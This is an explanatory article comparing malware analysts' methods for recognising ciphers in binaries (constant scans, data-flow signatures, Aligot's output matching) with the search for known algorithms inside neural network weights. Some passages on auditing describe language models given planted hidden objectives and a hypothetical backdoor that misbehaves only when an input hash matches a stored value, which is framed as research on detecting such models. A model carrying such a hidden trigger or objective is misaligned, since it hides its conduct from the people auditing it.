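# Finding known algorithms inside neural networks with methods from reverse engineering

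## Recognising an algorithm in program code and in network weights

Algorithm recognition means deciding whether a program contains a particular publicly described algorithm, such as the hash function MD5 or the numerical method gradient descent. Malware analysts do this for ciphers and hash functions, a practice that *R+R* (Fan, Biswas and Garman, 2024) traces back to 2001. More recently, researchers have tried something similar on neural networks, whose "code" is a long list of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

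In a typical malware case, ransomware has encrypted a company's files and an analyst has a copy of the program as a binary, which contains compiled machine instructions without the source code. Binaries are often very large, and *Where's Crypto?* (Meijer, Moonsamy and Wetzels, 2020) notes that inspecting them manually takes a long time even with heuristics. *Aligot* (Calvet, Fernandez and Marion, 2012) describes the usual way to avoid "cumbersome line-by-line analysis", which is to look for signs of a well-known cipher, since malware often relies on one. Identifying the cipher doesn't reveal the key, but makes it much easier to find, because the cipher's public description specifies how long the key is and where it enters the calculation.

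Identifying an algorithm correctly can help analysts work out how serious a flaw is, as a case from April 2026 shows. Check Point Research, in *VECT* (2026), examined a ransomware program that several published reports had described as using ChaCha20-Poly1305, a cipher combined with an integrity check. The integrity check adds a 16-byte tag to everything it encrypts, and Check Point found no such tag in any encrypted file. The program used the plain ChaCha20 cipher, in a standardised version that needs a 32-byte key and a 12-byte "nonce", a number meant to be used only once. In every file above 128 KB, the program encrypted four separate chunks with four fresh random nonces and left the parts between them unencrypted, but it wrote only the last nonce to disk. The analysts had to read the code around the cipher to find this flaw, but because they knew which cipher it was, they could conclude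 that three of the four chunks were lost for good, even to the attackers.

### What a compiled program keeps

The analyst's difficulty comes from compilation, the translation of source code into machine instructions. According to *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), compilation removes comments, most names of variables and functions, and much of the information about data types. It also turns loops and conditions into jumps between addresses. To make the program faster, the compiler may copy one function into the body of another, or write out a loop as a long run of repeated instructions. Software makers often then strip the binary of its remaining labels. *SK2Decompile* (2025) gives the example of a program with functions called "deadlock_search" and "change_victim"; after stripping, the analyst sees only names derived from memory addresses.

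For these reasons, a decompiler, which turns machine code back into readable code, cannot in general recover the original source code. Many different source programs could have produced the same binary.

Recognition is possible because the compiler must still preserve what the program does. If the source code encrypts with ChaCha20, the binary must too, even if the compiler has restructured the loops. Analysts therefore search for the cipher's fixed constants or its characteristic pattern of operations, or they run the code and compare its outputs with those of a reference implementation.

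### What a neural network is made of

A neural network is also a kind of program, but a very uniform one, made of layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The weights, which here include the added constants, are the fixed numbers that determine what the network computes. Training usually sets them by adjusting them in small steps until the network produces the right outputs on a set of examples. The activations are the intermediate values that the network computes, which, unlike the weights, change with the input.

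A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons (neurons between input and output) is small enough to work through by hand. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂.

On the input (1, 1) the hidden activations are h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0. On (1, 0) they are 1 and 0, and the output is 1. The network computes the logical function XOR, "one or the other but not both", by counting the ones and subtracting two if there are two. A file containing this network would hold only the weights 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1 and −2, without any mention of XOR or counting.

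Other sets of eight numbers would give the same output. Doubling every weight that feeds h₁ (here, both are 1) and halving the weight that leads out of it doesn't change the output, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). Neither does swapping the two hidden neurons. The same calculation can therefore be stored in infinitely many forms, much as one source program can compile to many binaries, and a search for one exact set of numbers would miss nearly all of them.

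Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and each layer adds to those numbers. Some of the additions come from layers of ordinary neurons like the ones above, and the rest come from attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions. At each position, a head scores how well every earlier position matches the current one, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and copies a mixture of information in those proportions. Its weights determine what counts as a match and what information the head copies. The proportions also depend on the text, so they are activations.

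### The comparison with reverse engineering

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what such weights compute. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The best-known statement of the parallel with software is *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), an essay by Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, which compares the field to reverse engineering a compiled program. In his analogy, the network's weights are the binary, and the architecture, meaning the fixed plan of layers and connections, is the processor that runs it. The activations are the program's memory while it runs, and a single neuron, or a direction in the space of activations, corresponds to a variable.

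Olah's main argument for taking this comparison seriously is that weights, like program code, are a finite description of what happens on every possible input. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input size, so nobody can understand a large program by trying them all, but reverse engineers can understand it by studying the code. For large models, the weights run to hundreds of billions of numbers. Olah also concluded from the comparison that one should expect the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program.

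The essay also identifies the step likely to be hardest, which is dividing memory into variables. A reverse engineer has to do this before the instructions make sense, because "y = x + 5" means little to someone who does not know what x and y are. This is easier in conventional programs, where most bytes in memory stand for one thing, than in networks, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In those cases the natural unit is something other than the neuron.

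The person who wrote a ransomware program usually chose its cipher by name, whereas no one writes the source code of a trained network. The idea that a network's weights contain a clean algorithm at all is therefore a hypothesis, which may hold for some networks and fail for others. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls this hypothesis a guiding belief of the field and adds that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

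Still, an analyst can study a network in the same two ways as a program. The analyst can examine the weights without running the network, like reading a binary without executing it, or run the network and record its activations, like watching a program execute. Most interpretability research takes the second approach. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) concerns the less common first approach, with a language model that receives only the weights, as text. The paper compares this to reading a program rather than observing a computation.

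### Function, algorithm and location

Saying that a network "does MD5" or "does gradient descent" can mean that it produces the right outputs for its inputs, that it uses a particular algorithm to compute them, or that someone can identify the neurons and attention heads that carry out the algorithm. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Sorting is the standard example of how different algorithms can compute the same function. Insertion sort takes the items of a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list into halves, sorts each half, and merges them. Both return the same output for every list of numbers, so comparing outputs cannot tell them apart, but comparing intermediate values can. Given 4, 3, 2, 1, insertion sort passes through 3, 4, 2, 1 and then 2, 3, 4, 1. Merge sort has 3, 4, 1, 2 just before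 the final merge, an arrangement that insertion sort never produces from this list.

Different networks can also compute the same function. Suppose a second network has hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and outputs h₁ + h₂. This output is the distance between the two inputs, which is again XOR when the inputs are zeros and ones.

| Inputs | Counting network: h₁, h₂ | Output | Distance network: h₁, h₂ | Output |
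|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The outputs agree on every row, but the activations differ on two of them. After the first layer, the counting network has the same activations for 0, 1 as for 1, 0, while the distance network has different ones. The outputs also differ on some inputs outside the intended set. Given 0.5 and 0.5, the counting network returns 1 and the distance network returns 0. A behavioural fingerprint consists of inputs and outputs, or intermediate values, that distinguish one algorithm from others in this way.

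With ciphers, an analyst who has identified the function has in practice learned most of what there is to learn about the algorithm. Calvet and colleagues point out that a single observed case, in which a given key and encrypted text produce a given decrypted text, almost certainly identifies the cipher, since another cipher is very unlikely to produce the same result. Knowing that a program sorts a list or adds two numbers, however, does not show which algorithm it uses.

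Disabling one attention head may ruin a model's answers, which shows a researcher where something important happens but not what it is. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a complete explanation as having two parts, a "what" (the algorithm) and a "where" (its place in the network). The paper also found that neither part has to be unique. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tested two candidate algorithms on it with interchange interventions, which replace an internal value with the one computed on another input to test what that value represents. Both candidates passed perfectly, each in several places in the network. Larger networks might leave less room for such coincidences, but the result shows that a perfect score alone does not prove an explanation correct.

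### Recognition and discovery

In recognition, the researcher starts with a candidate algorithm, such as MD5, and tests whether it is present. In discovery, the researcher has no candidate and must work out what the algorithm is as well as where it is. Méloux and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, using the labels "what-then-where" and "where-then-what". The most common form of discovery in networks is circuit discovery. The researcher chooses a behaviour and then looks for the components that produce it, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes.

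Recognition is easier than discovery when the right algorithm is on the list of candidates, because the researcher knows in advance which intermediate values to expect and what would count as a failure. But it depends on having a good list. Méloux and colleagues observe that there is no systematic way to choose which candidates to test on a network, and that researchers have so far proposed a few by hand. Malware analysts are better off because the ciphers in common use are few and have names. Even so, some programs contain secret, proprietary ciphers that are on no list. For these, Meijer and colleagues built a tool whose signatures describe whole classes of cipher rather than individual ones. This falls between recognition and discovery, because the analyst learns what kind of cipher it is but still has to work out the details.

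One reason to search a model for a known algorithm is that, if the model implements it, what is already known about the algorithm also applies to the model, including which inputs it fails on. The VECT analysts used this kind of knowledge when they inferred from the cipher's specification which data was lost.

Another reason is auditing, the attempt to find out what a model does that its users do not know about. Researchers practise with auditing games, in which someone trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and a tool is judged by whether it helps an auditor uncover it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes these games as a prominent way to measure interpretability tools. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this kind. The researchers added small sets of extra weights to two language models, each set carrying one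 hidden objective, such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert or defending Ptolemy's astronomy. They then examined the part of the models' activations that a reference built from other models could not account for, and isolated features there that were tied to the objectives. Suppressing those features reduced the planted behaviour from its full rate to zero, while answers to control prompts remained free of it.

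That is a strong result, but it depended on text in which the hidden objective was already visible. Suppose instead that a model computes a hash of its input and misbehaves only when the hash equals one stored value. An auditor could try millions of prompts without triggering the misbehaviour, and circuit discovery would have no behaviour to start from. The weights that compute the hash would still be in the model's file, and an auditor who knew the hash function's public description could look for them.

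## Malware analysis: searching for constants and data-flow patterns

Many ciphers and hash functions depend on fixed numbers that their designers published with the algorithm. A program that used other numbers would get different results, so an analyst who wants to know whether a binary contains MD5 can begin by searching the file for MD5's numbers.

### Scanning for constants

MD5 starts from four 32-bit numbers, given here in hexadecimal (base 16, marked by "0x"):

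0x67452301, 0xEFCDAB89, 0x98BADCFE, 0x10325476

An ordinary PC stores the lowest byte of a number first, so a program that keeps these four together contains the bytes 01 23 45 67 89 AB CD EF FE DC BA 98 76 54 32 10. MD5 then works through 64 steps, each with its own constant from the sine function:

Tᵢ = 2³² × |sin i|, rounded down, for i = 1 to 64 (in radians)

The first step uses sin 1, about 0.84147, which gives the constant 3,614,090,360, or 0xD76AA478. Designers take constants from a familiar source unrelated to hashing, such as the sine function, to show that they did not pick them to hide a weakness.

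The cipher AES uses a 256-byte table, called an S-box, to replace each byte with another. The table begins 63 7C 77 7B, so 0 becomes 0x63 and 1 becomes 0x7C. The Tiny Encryption Algorithm (TEA) has a single constant, 0x9E3779B9, which is 2³² divided by the golden ratio.

Several tools automate the search. FindCrypt and Signsrch each come with a list of known constants. FindCrypt is a plug-in for IDA, a program that displays machine code as readable instructions, and Signsrch is a separate program that scans any file. With YARA, a pattern-matching tool, analysts write their own rules. A rule has a name, some byte strings and a condition, for example that all four of MD5's starting numbers occur in the file. That rule would also match the hash function SHA-1, which uses the same four starting numbers and a fifth, so a more specific rule for MD5 also includes the sine constants.

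In *Cryptographic Function Identification in Obfuscated Binary Programs*, Calvet (2012) ran eight such tools on a program that contained TEA. Crypto Searcher and Signsrch reported only TEA. Three others listed several candidates, such as "TEA/RC5/RC6", and the remaining three, including FindCrypt, reported nothing. The lists are understandable because RC5, RC6 and a later version of TEA all use the number 0x9E3779B9. All eight reported nothing for a second implementation of TEA that had no recognisable constants.

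A constant can be missing from a file even if nobody tried to hide it. In 32-bit arithmetic, which discards multiples of 2³², adding 0x9E3779B9 is the same as subtracting 0x61C88647 because the two constants sum to 2³², so a compiler may use either form. Other ciphers have no constants to find. RC4, for example, fills a table with the numbers 0 to 255 in order and then shuffles them with the key. All eight of Calvet's tools missed it too.

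*CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests reverse engineering on 48 ciphers that the researchers programmed from scratch. Signsrch identified 20 of them, with or without heavy compiler optimisation. When the researchers stored the constants in scrambled form and had the program restore them at run time with XOR, Signsrch identified one.

Scanning for constants can be far more reliable when they form a large table. *Static Detection of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms in Stripped Binaries* (Bin Junaid, 2026) applies this method to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two 2024 standards designed to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM needs a table of 128 powers of 17, each reduced to its remainder after division by 3329. Some programs store these remainders directly, beginning 1, 1729, 2580, 3289. Others multiply each power by 2¹⁶ before taking the remainder, which speeds up later arithmetic, so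 their tables begin 2285, 2571, 2970, 1812. A third group also subtracts 3329 from the larger entries of this second table, which then begins −1044, −758, −359, −1517.

Bin Junaid's tool, Kestrel, converts all of these to the plain form before comparing them. To undo the multiplication by 2¹⁶, it multiplies each entry by 169 and again takes the remainder after dividing by 3329. For the first entry, 2285 × 169 = 386,165 = 116 × 3329 + 1, which leaves 1, as in the plain table. The entry −1044 also becomes 1. Kestrel then counts how many of the 128 expected values occur in a stretch of data, in any order, because some compiled versions rearrange the table.

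Kestrel found all 128 values in every build of ML-KEM that Bin Junaid tested, from four independent code bases. A scan of 6,224 programs on a Linux system produced no false positives and found twelve programs whose use of ML-KEM nobody had catalogued. Bin Junaid attributes these results to the values being stored in a data table, which compilers leave alone even though they rewrite instructions freely. He rejected another ML-KEM constant, 62209, as primary evidence because it sits inside an instruction. A programmer can still defeat the scan by having the program calculate the table at startup, which takes only about a hundred multiplications.

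Network weights need a similar conversion before anyone can compare them with a reference, but the XOR network in the previous section had infinitely many equivalent forms, compared with a handful of stored forms for the ML-KEM table.

### Instructions and their constants

In *Automatic Identification of Cryptographic Primitives in Software*, Gröbert (2010) built signatures from pairs of an instruction and a constant, because a pair can be more distinctive than the constant alone. For example, the number 4 occurs in almost every program, but the instruction "rotate left by 4 bits", which MD5 contains, is much rarer. Gröbert recorded the instructions that several implementations of each algorithm executed and kept the pairs that all of them shared. For a narrower signature, he kept only the pairs that no other algorithm in his collection used. He then scored each program by the percentage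 of a signature's pairs that occurred in it. Gröbert published the work with Carsten Willems and Thorsten Holz in 2011.

The narrow signature for MD5 worked well, scoring 100% on all three MD5 programs and at most 29% on the twelve others. The narrow signature for RC4 kept only two pairs, and both also appeared in AES, DES and MD5 programs from the library Crypto++, so those programs also scored 100%. AES had no narrow signature, and its broad one scored 100% on a DES program and 59% on a test program that only XORed its data. Many of the pairs reflect how a library's programmers write code, so different algorithms from one library can look alike.

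Analysts can also search for ciphers without using constants. Ciphers scramble bits, so their code has an unusually high share of XORs, shifts and rotations. Gröbert credits this idea to Wang and colleagues (2008), who tracked this share over a program's whole run, and to Caballero and colleagues (2009), who calculated it for each function or block of code. He tried both methods on a recording of an encrypted web download. Caballero's found the core of AES, while Wang's produced no result.

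A high share suggests that code is cryptographic but doesn't show which cipher it is. It can also wrongly flag the software of embedded devices, which, as Meijer and colleagues point out, constantly switches single bits to control hardware. *Mnemocrypt*, a more recent plug-in for IDA, combines many measures of a function's structure and contents in a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among decision trees. Its designers aimed mainly to avoid false positives, which mislead analysts, but the tool still only separates cryptographic functions from other ones.

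### From instructions to a graph

An analyst can identify an algorithm that has no distinctive constants by looking at how its operations connect. In a given cipher, the result of a certain addition always goes into a certain rotation, whichever registers the compiler uses to hold it. A data-flow graph records these connections. Its nodes are inputs, constants and operations, and an arrow runs from each value to every operation that uses it.

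Other tools compare control flow, the order in which blocks of instructions can run. In *Detection of cryptographic algorithms with grap*, Benedetti, Thierry and Francq (2017) derived control-flow patterns for AES and ChaCha20 from the compiled code of popular implementations. In his talk *Identification d'Algorithmes Cryptographiques dans du Code Natif*, Lestringant (2018) argues that control flow cannot identify ciphers precisely, because the common kinds contain few conditional branches. He presents a data-flow method that he published with Frédéric Guihéry and Pierre-Alain Fouque in 2015.

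Lestringant's method starts from a recording of the program's execution. The analyst must already know roughly where the cipher is and select that part of the recording. The software turns it into a graph, simplifies the graph with eleven kinds of rewriting, and searches it for the graphs of known algorithms. For one library's version of AES, the rewriting reduced the graph from 3,209 nodes to 1,693, and the whole analysis took about two-thirds of a second.

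Meijer and colleagues wanted a method that didn't rely on the analyst's selection. They also wanted to avoid running the program, because the software of embedded devices often depends on hardware that is hard to simulate. Their tool, Where's Crypto?, uses symbolic execution, which steps through the instructions with symbols in place of unknown inputs. For example, if a register holds x and the next instruction adds 3, the register then holds the expression x + 3.

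Building the data-flow graph becomes harder at a branch that depends on an unknown input, such as the test that ends a loop over a message of unknown length. The first time the tool reaches such a branch, it copies its work so far and follows both directions. If one direction leads back to the same branch, the code is probably a loop. The tool then keeps taking that direction until it has completed four rounds, and exits the loop. It produces one graph for a message that never enters the loop and another for four rounds.

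The tool adds nodes to the graph for each instruction and tracks which node represents each register's current value. It does the same for memory, so if the program stores a value and later loads it from the same address, the graph connects the value directly to its next use.

### Normalising the graph

Two compilers can produce different graphs from the same source code, so the tool needs normalisation, the rewriting of equivalent forms into one standard form. Suppose the source code contains 2(x + 3). One compiler might add 3 to x and shift the result left by one bit, which doubles a binary number. Another might add x to itself and then add 6. Written as nested operations, these are

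SHIFT(ADD(x, 3), 1) and ADD(ADD(x, x), 6).

One of the rules in Where's Crypto? covers doubling. It turns a shift by one bit, the addition of a value to itself, and a multiplication by 2 all into MULT(…, 2). Applied to the two graphs, it gives

MULT(ADD(x, 3), 2) and ADD(MULT(x, 2), 6).

The right-hand graph is now in its final form. In the left-hand graph, another rule multiplies out the bracket, giving ADD(MULT(x, 2), MULT(3, 2)), and a third rule replaces an operation on constants with its result, so that MULT(3, 2) becomes 6. Both graphs are then ADD(MULT(x, 2), 6).

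Meijer and colleagues found many of the less obvious rules by running the tool on code that should have produced identical graphs and checking where they differed. Equivalent programs may still produce different graphs under these rules, and code from a very different compiler may need new ones.

The rewriting leaves some nodes unused, such as ADD(x, 3) in the example. The tool removes these nodes, then any that become unused as a result, and so on. It keeps the function's return value, calls to other functions, and anything the function writes outside its own temporary memory. The remaining nodes describe how the outputs depend on the inputs.

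The tool then searches the larger graph for the signature, which is a smaller graph. Every node of the signature must match a node with the same operation and connections. This problem, called subgraph isomorphism, can take exponentially long to solve. The tool uses a method that Julian Ullmann published in 1976, which tries assignments of nodes one by one and backtracks when one fails.

Normalisation can also erase the pattern the analyst is looking for. In Lestringant's tests, this happened with MD5 when the selected code included the instructions that set the four starting numbers. The rewriting then treated those numbers as known constants, calculated parts of the first steps in advance, and removed operations that the signature required. Partly for this reason, Meijer and colleagues follow loops for four rounds, so that two complete rounds remain even if the first and last merge with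 the surrounding code.

A neural network is already a data-flow graph, so analysts don't have to reconstruct one from instructions. But its nodes are all multiplications, additions and ReLUs, so a signature with an XOR node would never match. Another difficulty is that networks that compute the same function can have different graphs, as the two XOR networks in the previous section do. No general rule of algebra could turn one into the other, because their outputs match only when the inputs are zeros and ones. A rewriting rule would have to depend on which values the inputs can take.

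### Signatures for one algorithm and for a class

Where's Crypto? has signatures for the individual algorithms AES, MD5, SHA-1 and XTEA, the later version of TEA. The signature for MD5 covers all 64 steps and has between 458 and 618 nodes, depending on the variant. To compare their tool with Lestringant's, Meijer and colleagues compiled AES, MD5 and XTEA with three compilers at every available optimisation level. The tool found the algorithm in every case, and no search took longer than 348 milliseconds.

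For secret ciphers, the tool has the class signatures mentioned in the previous section. One class is the Feistel cipher, which includes DES. A Feistel cipher splits each block of data into a left half L and a right half R, and in every round i it calculates

Lᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ

Rᵢ₊₁ = Lᵢ ⊕ F(Rᵢ, Kᵢ)

where ⊕ is XOR, Kᵢ is a part of the key, and the function F differs from cipher to cipher. The signature fixes the XOR and the exchange of halves and puts wildcards in place of F. Each wildcard matches a single operation of any kind, so the signature needs a separate version for every length of F, from one operation to eight.

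Another class signature describes shift registers, which many cheap devices use to generate a stream of key bits. In each round, the program shifts a row of bits by one place and fills the gap with a bit calculated from the old ones. The last class covers algorithms that process data in blocks and use each block's result when processing the next, as MD5 does. Processing one block can involve so many operations that wildcards would be impractical. The tool instead looks for three evenly spaced reads from memory and checks whether the path from the first to the second has the same shape as the path from the second to the third.

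A match on the Feistel signature shows where the cipher is and which part of it is the unknown function F.

### What Where's Crypto? found and missed

Meijer and colleagues first ran the tool on four programs from OpenWRT, an open-source operating system for routers, using an ordinary desktop computer. It took between 7 and 40 minutes per program and found most of the algorithms, though some only after the researchers relaxed the default limits on time or on how far the tool follows function calls.

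They then tested eleven ciphers and hash functions, most of them once secret, including those in Mifare Classic access cards, car immobilisers, GSM telephones and satellite phones. The class signatures matched ten, though the researchers had not adjusted any of them to fit a particular sample. For five of the ten, the tool had to follow function calls more than four levels deep, instead of the default two.

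The last test used software from industrial controllers and a car.

| Device | Size | Time | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson ControlWave Micro | 1,717 KB | 88 min | DES, AES, MD5 | – |
| Emerson ControlWave XFC | 1,344 KB | 46 min | DES, MD5 | – |
| Schneider Electric M340 | 4,133 KB | 83 min | MD5 | – |
| Volkswagen IPC | 512 KB | 12 min | – | Megamos |

Megamos, a cipher for car immobilisers, was the only proprietary algorithm in these four files. The test on real devices therefore confirms that the tool can find public algorithms in large files, but the evidence that it can find proprietary ones comes from the eleven samples, which the researchers compiled from published source code.

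The tool missed Megamos because a data-flow graph doesn't show how a value can control which instructions run. The cipher contains a shift register, which the tool has a signature for. Usually a program calculates the new bit and inserts it into the register, so the graph has an arrow from the calculation to the register. The Volkswagen code instead used an if-statement that changed the register one way if the calculation returned 1 and another way otherwise. The calculation decides which instructions run but doesn't supply a value to any of them, so the graph has no arrow. Meijer and colleagues had ruled out such cases in advance, reasoning that cryptographic code should avoid branches that depend on secret data because they can leak the secret through timing.

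The tool failed on one of the eleven samples, the British government cipher Red Pike, because the signature requires an XOR. Red Pike has the structure of a Feistel cipher but combines the halves by addition. The tool missed RC2, one of the ciphers in the router software, for the same reason. It also missed Twofish, which does use XOR but has a function F longer than eight operations. Extending the signature would have slowed the search severely.

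Some of the false positives are debatable. The tool reported a Feistel cipher in the part of AES that prepares the key, and the steps there can be written in Feistel form. The more serious errors concerned CAST, ARIA and SM4, which the tool misidentified as AES. All three use lookup tables in much the same way as fast versions of AES do. The ciphers differ mainly in the numbers in the tables, but the graph records only that the program looks something up. SM4's table begins D6 90 E9 FE and that of AES begins 63 7C 77 7B, so scanning the same file for constants could have corrected at least the SM4 error.

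### Language models that name ciphers

Since 2024, researchers have also trained or prompted language models to recognise cryptographic code. *FoC* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model (220 million parameters) to describe decompiled functions in plain English. A separate program then searched the descriptions for the names of algorithms. On four programs containing 70 hand-labelled algorithms, this method identified 46 and reported 5 that were absent. Signsrch identified 21, a set of YARA rules 17 and FindCrypt 14, all without false positives.

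Where's Crypto? identified only 4, but the comparison puts it at a disadvantage because the available version handles only 32-bit programs and the researchers counted it as supporting four algorithms. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) observes that FoC's training also relied on a list, made up of keywords for cryptographic classes, that someone had to compile beforehand.

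General-purpose models no longer need special training for this task. Chen and colleagues tested eight of them on CREBench, which contains 432 variants of 48 ciphers. Each model received the binary and its decompiled code, and could run commands and debug the program. It had to name the cipher, extract the key, rewrite the encryption in Python and recover a secret input. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 64 out of 100 when the researchers counted the best of three attempts.

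Three human experts scored 92 on the 48 variants with hidden constants, while GPT-5.4 scored 48. The experts found keys easily but had more difficulty identifying the cipher, partly because little public information exists on some of the variants. All eight models were available by April 2026, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

Language models do well on some ciphers that constant scanners miss. RC4, which has no constants, was the easiest of the 48 ciphers, with an average score of 92 across the eight models. This is probably because RC4 is short and famous, and its shuffling loop is easy to recognise in decompiled code. But the models also relied on constants when they were available. Hiding the constants reduced the models' success at naming ciphers more than compiler optimisation did.

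The models tended to name a well-known cipher when they could not identify the exact one. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly answered "AES" 306 times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly answered "Twofish" 150 times. The models most often mistook Square, MAGENTA and ARIA for AES, and Where's Crypto? also confused ARIA with AES. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the general design of a cipher and then name the most familiar cipher with that design. An analyst can catch this kind of error by encrypting a test block with AES and comparing the result with the program's output.

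## Malware analysis: running the code and comparing outputs

Comparing a program's output with that of a reference cipher can work even if obfuscation has hidden every static signature. Obfuscation means rewriting code so that it does the same thing but is harder to analyse, and a small change can be enough to hide a signature. All eight scanners missed one of the TEA programs in the previous section because Calvet and colleagues had replaced the instruction that loads the constant 0x9E3779B9 with two instructions that each add half of it.

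Malware authors usually go further. The Mebroot malware used control-flow flattening, which puts a program's blocks of code inside one large loop, where a variable selects the next block to run. Other programs contain arithmetic that doesn't affect the result but misleads tools that count XORs and shifts. Packers such as AsProtect compress or encrypt the code, which restores itself in memory when it runs.

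These tricks must not change what the cipher computes. Malware that receives commands encrypted with RC4 has to decrypt them exactly as RC4 does, or the output will be noise.

### How much one matching output proves

Calvet and colleagues built their tool, Aligot, on this fact and on the first section's point that a single match of key, input and output almost certainly identifies a cipher.

If a wrong candidate's output is unrelated to the observed one, so that each bit agrees with probability 1/2 independently of the others, an n-bit output will match by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For the 128-bit outputs of AES and MD5, that is one in 2¹²⁸, or about one in 3 × 10³⁸. The risk of a false match grows in proportion to the number of candidates tried, but even after a trillion wrong attempts it would be only about 2⁻⁸⁸. For TEA, whose output has 64 bits, the risk after a trillion attempts would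 be about one in 18 million.

With a one-bit output, a wrong candidate matches half the time, so the analyst needs many tests on independently chosen inputs. Twenty matches in a row would happen by chance about once in a million tries, and 128 matches would be as strong evidence as matching a single 128-bit AES block.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for unrelated ciphers, because designers try to make cipher outputs look random. It fails for related functions. Triple DES, for example, gives the same output as DES when all three of its keys equal the DES key. If two one-bit functions agree on 99% of inputs, twenty random tests will fail to separate them 82% of the time, and reducing that chance to one in a million takes about 1,400 tests. The hypothetical model in the first section is an extreme case. It misbehaves only when the hash of its input equals a stored value, so random tests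 would not distinguish it from a model that never misbehaves.

### How Aligot finds the inputs and outputs

In an obfuscated program, the analyst doesn't know where the cipher starts or which bytes are the key. Aligot finds both in five steps.

The first step is to record an execution trace, a list of every instruction the program ran, in order, with the values each one read and wrote. Aligot uses Pin, an Intel tool that inserts recording code into a running program. The trace includes code that the program unpacked or rewrote in memory.

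Aligot then looks for loops, because ciphers apply the same operations to many pieces of data. It uses loops rather than functions because obfuscated code often lacks recognisable function boundaries. It defines a loop as a sequence of instructions that occurs at least twice in a row in the trace. This includes loops that the compiler has written out in full, but usually excludes the artificial loop created by control-flow flattening, which runs different instructions each time round. To find loops inside loops, Aligot replaces each loop with a label and searches again. For example, in the trace A B B B C A B B C, where each letter is a block of instructions, replacing each run of Bs with X gives A X C A X C, which is a loop because A X C occurs twice in a row.

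Some ciphers, including RC4, consist of several loops in a row, so in the third step Aligot connects two loops if the earlier one writes to memory that the later one reads. It also tests parts of each connected group separately, in case the program passes one cipher's output straight to another.

The fourth step extracts the parameters. Aligot groups bytes that are adjacent in memory and handled by the same instruction. A group is an input if the loop read it before writing to it, and an output if the loop wrote to it. Calvet and colleagues illustrate this with a program that XORs an eight-byte text with an eight-byte key:

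CAFEBABECAFEBABE ⊕ DEADBEEFDEADBEEF = 1453045114530451

Aligot recovered all three values from the trace. It also picked up a counter, a length and several memory addresses, which have nothing to do with the cipher.

Finally, Aligot runs its reference implementations. The key could be any of the extracted values, or the program could have split it between registers, so Aligot joins the values in every order and tries every result of the right length. Even the small XOR program yields 22 possible eight-byte inputs. Aligot reports a match if a reference implementation produces one of the observed outputs.

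### What Aligot found

Calvet and colleagues tested Aligot on eight programs of their own and on seven malware samples.

| Algorithm | Own programs | Malware | Part that Aligot matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA | 2 | Storm Worm, Silent Banker (both a variant) | Whole cipher |
| RC4 | 1 | Sality (4 samples) | Whole cipher |
| AES | 2 | Waledac | Inner rounds |
| MD5 | 2 | Waledac | Main loop |
| RSA | 1 | – | Modular multiplication |

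For AES, Aligot compares only the inner rounds, because the first and last rounds differ from the others and lie outside the main loop. For RSA, a public-key cipher, it recognises one basic operation. RSA's outer loop performs either one or two operations in each round, depending on a bit of the key, so its instructions don't repeat the way Aligot requires.

The four Sality samples had very different code, with 4 to 17 blocks in the RC4 part, but Aligot identified RC4 in all of them. It also showed that the key was always at the same distance from the start of the file. An analyst could use this to write a program that decrypts new samples without running them.

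Published analyses had reported TEA in Storm Worm, but Aligot found no match. When Calvet and colleagues read the code by hand, they discovered that its brackets were in the wrong places. TEA repeatedly subtracts

((y << 4) + k₂) ⊕ (y + sum) ⊕ ((y >> 5) + k₃)

whereas Storm Worm subtracts

(y << 4) + (k₂ ⊕ y) + (sum ⊕ (y >> 5)) + k₃

where << and >> shift bits to the left and right. The brackets matter because, for example, (1 + 2) ⊕ 3 is 0 but 1 + (2 ⊕ 3) is 2. The researchers found the same faulty code on a Russian website, named it "Russian-TEA" and added it to Aligot's library. Aligot then identified it in Storm Worm and also in Silent Banker, which four of the eight signature scanners had labelled as TEA. The shared mistake suggests that the two malware families had the same authors or copied from the same source.

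Aligot was slow. It took 51 minutes to analyse the Waledac sample and between 4 and 15 hours for each of the others, and it spent most of that time finding and connecting the loops.

### CryptoHunt: comparing formulas instead of values

Aligot also works only if the key and the text appear in memory in the form that the reference implementation uses. A programmer can prevent this by packing a 15-bit number and a 17-bit number into one 32-bit word. Aligot extracts whole bytes, so it would recover neither number separately.

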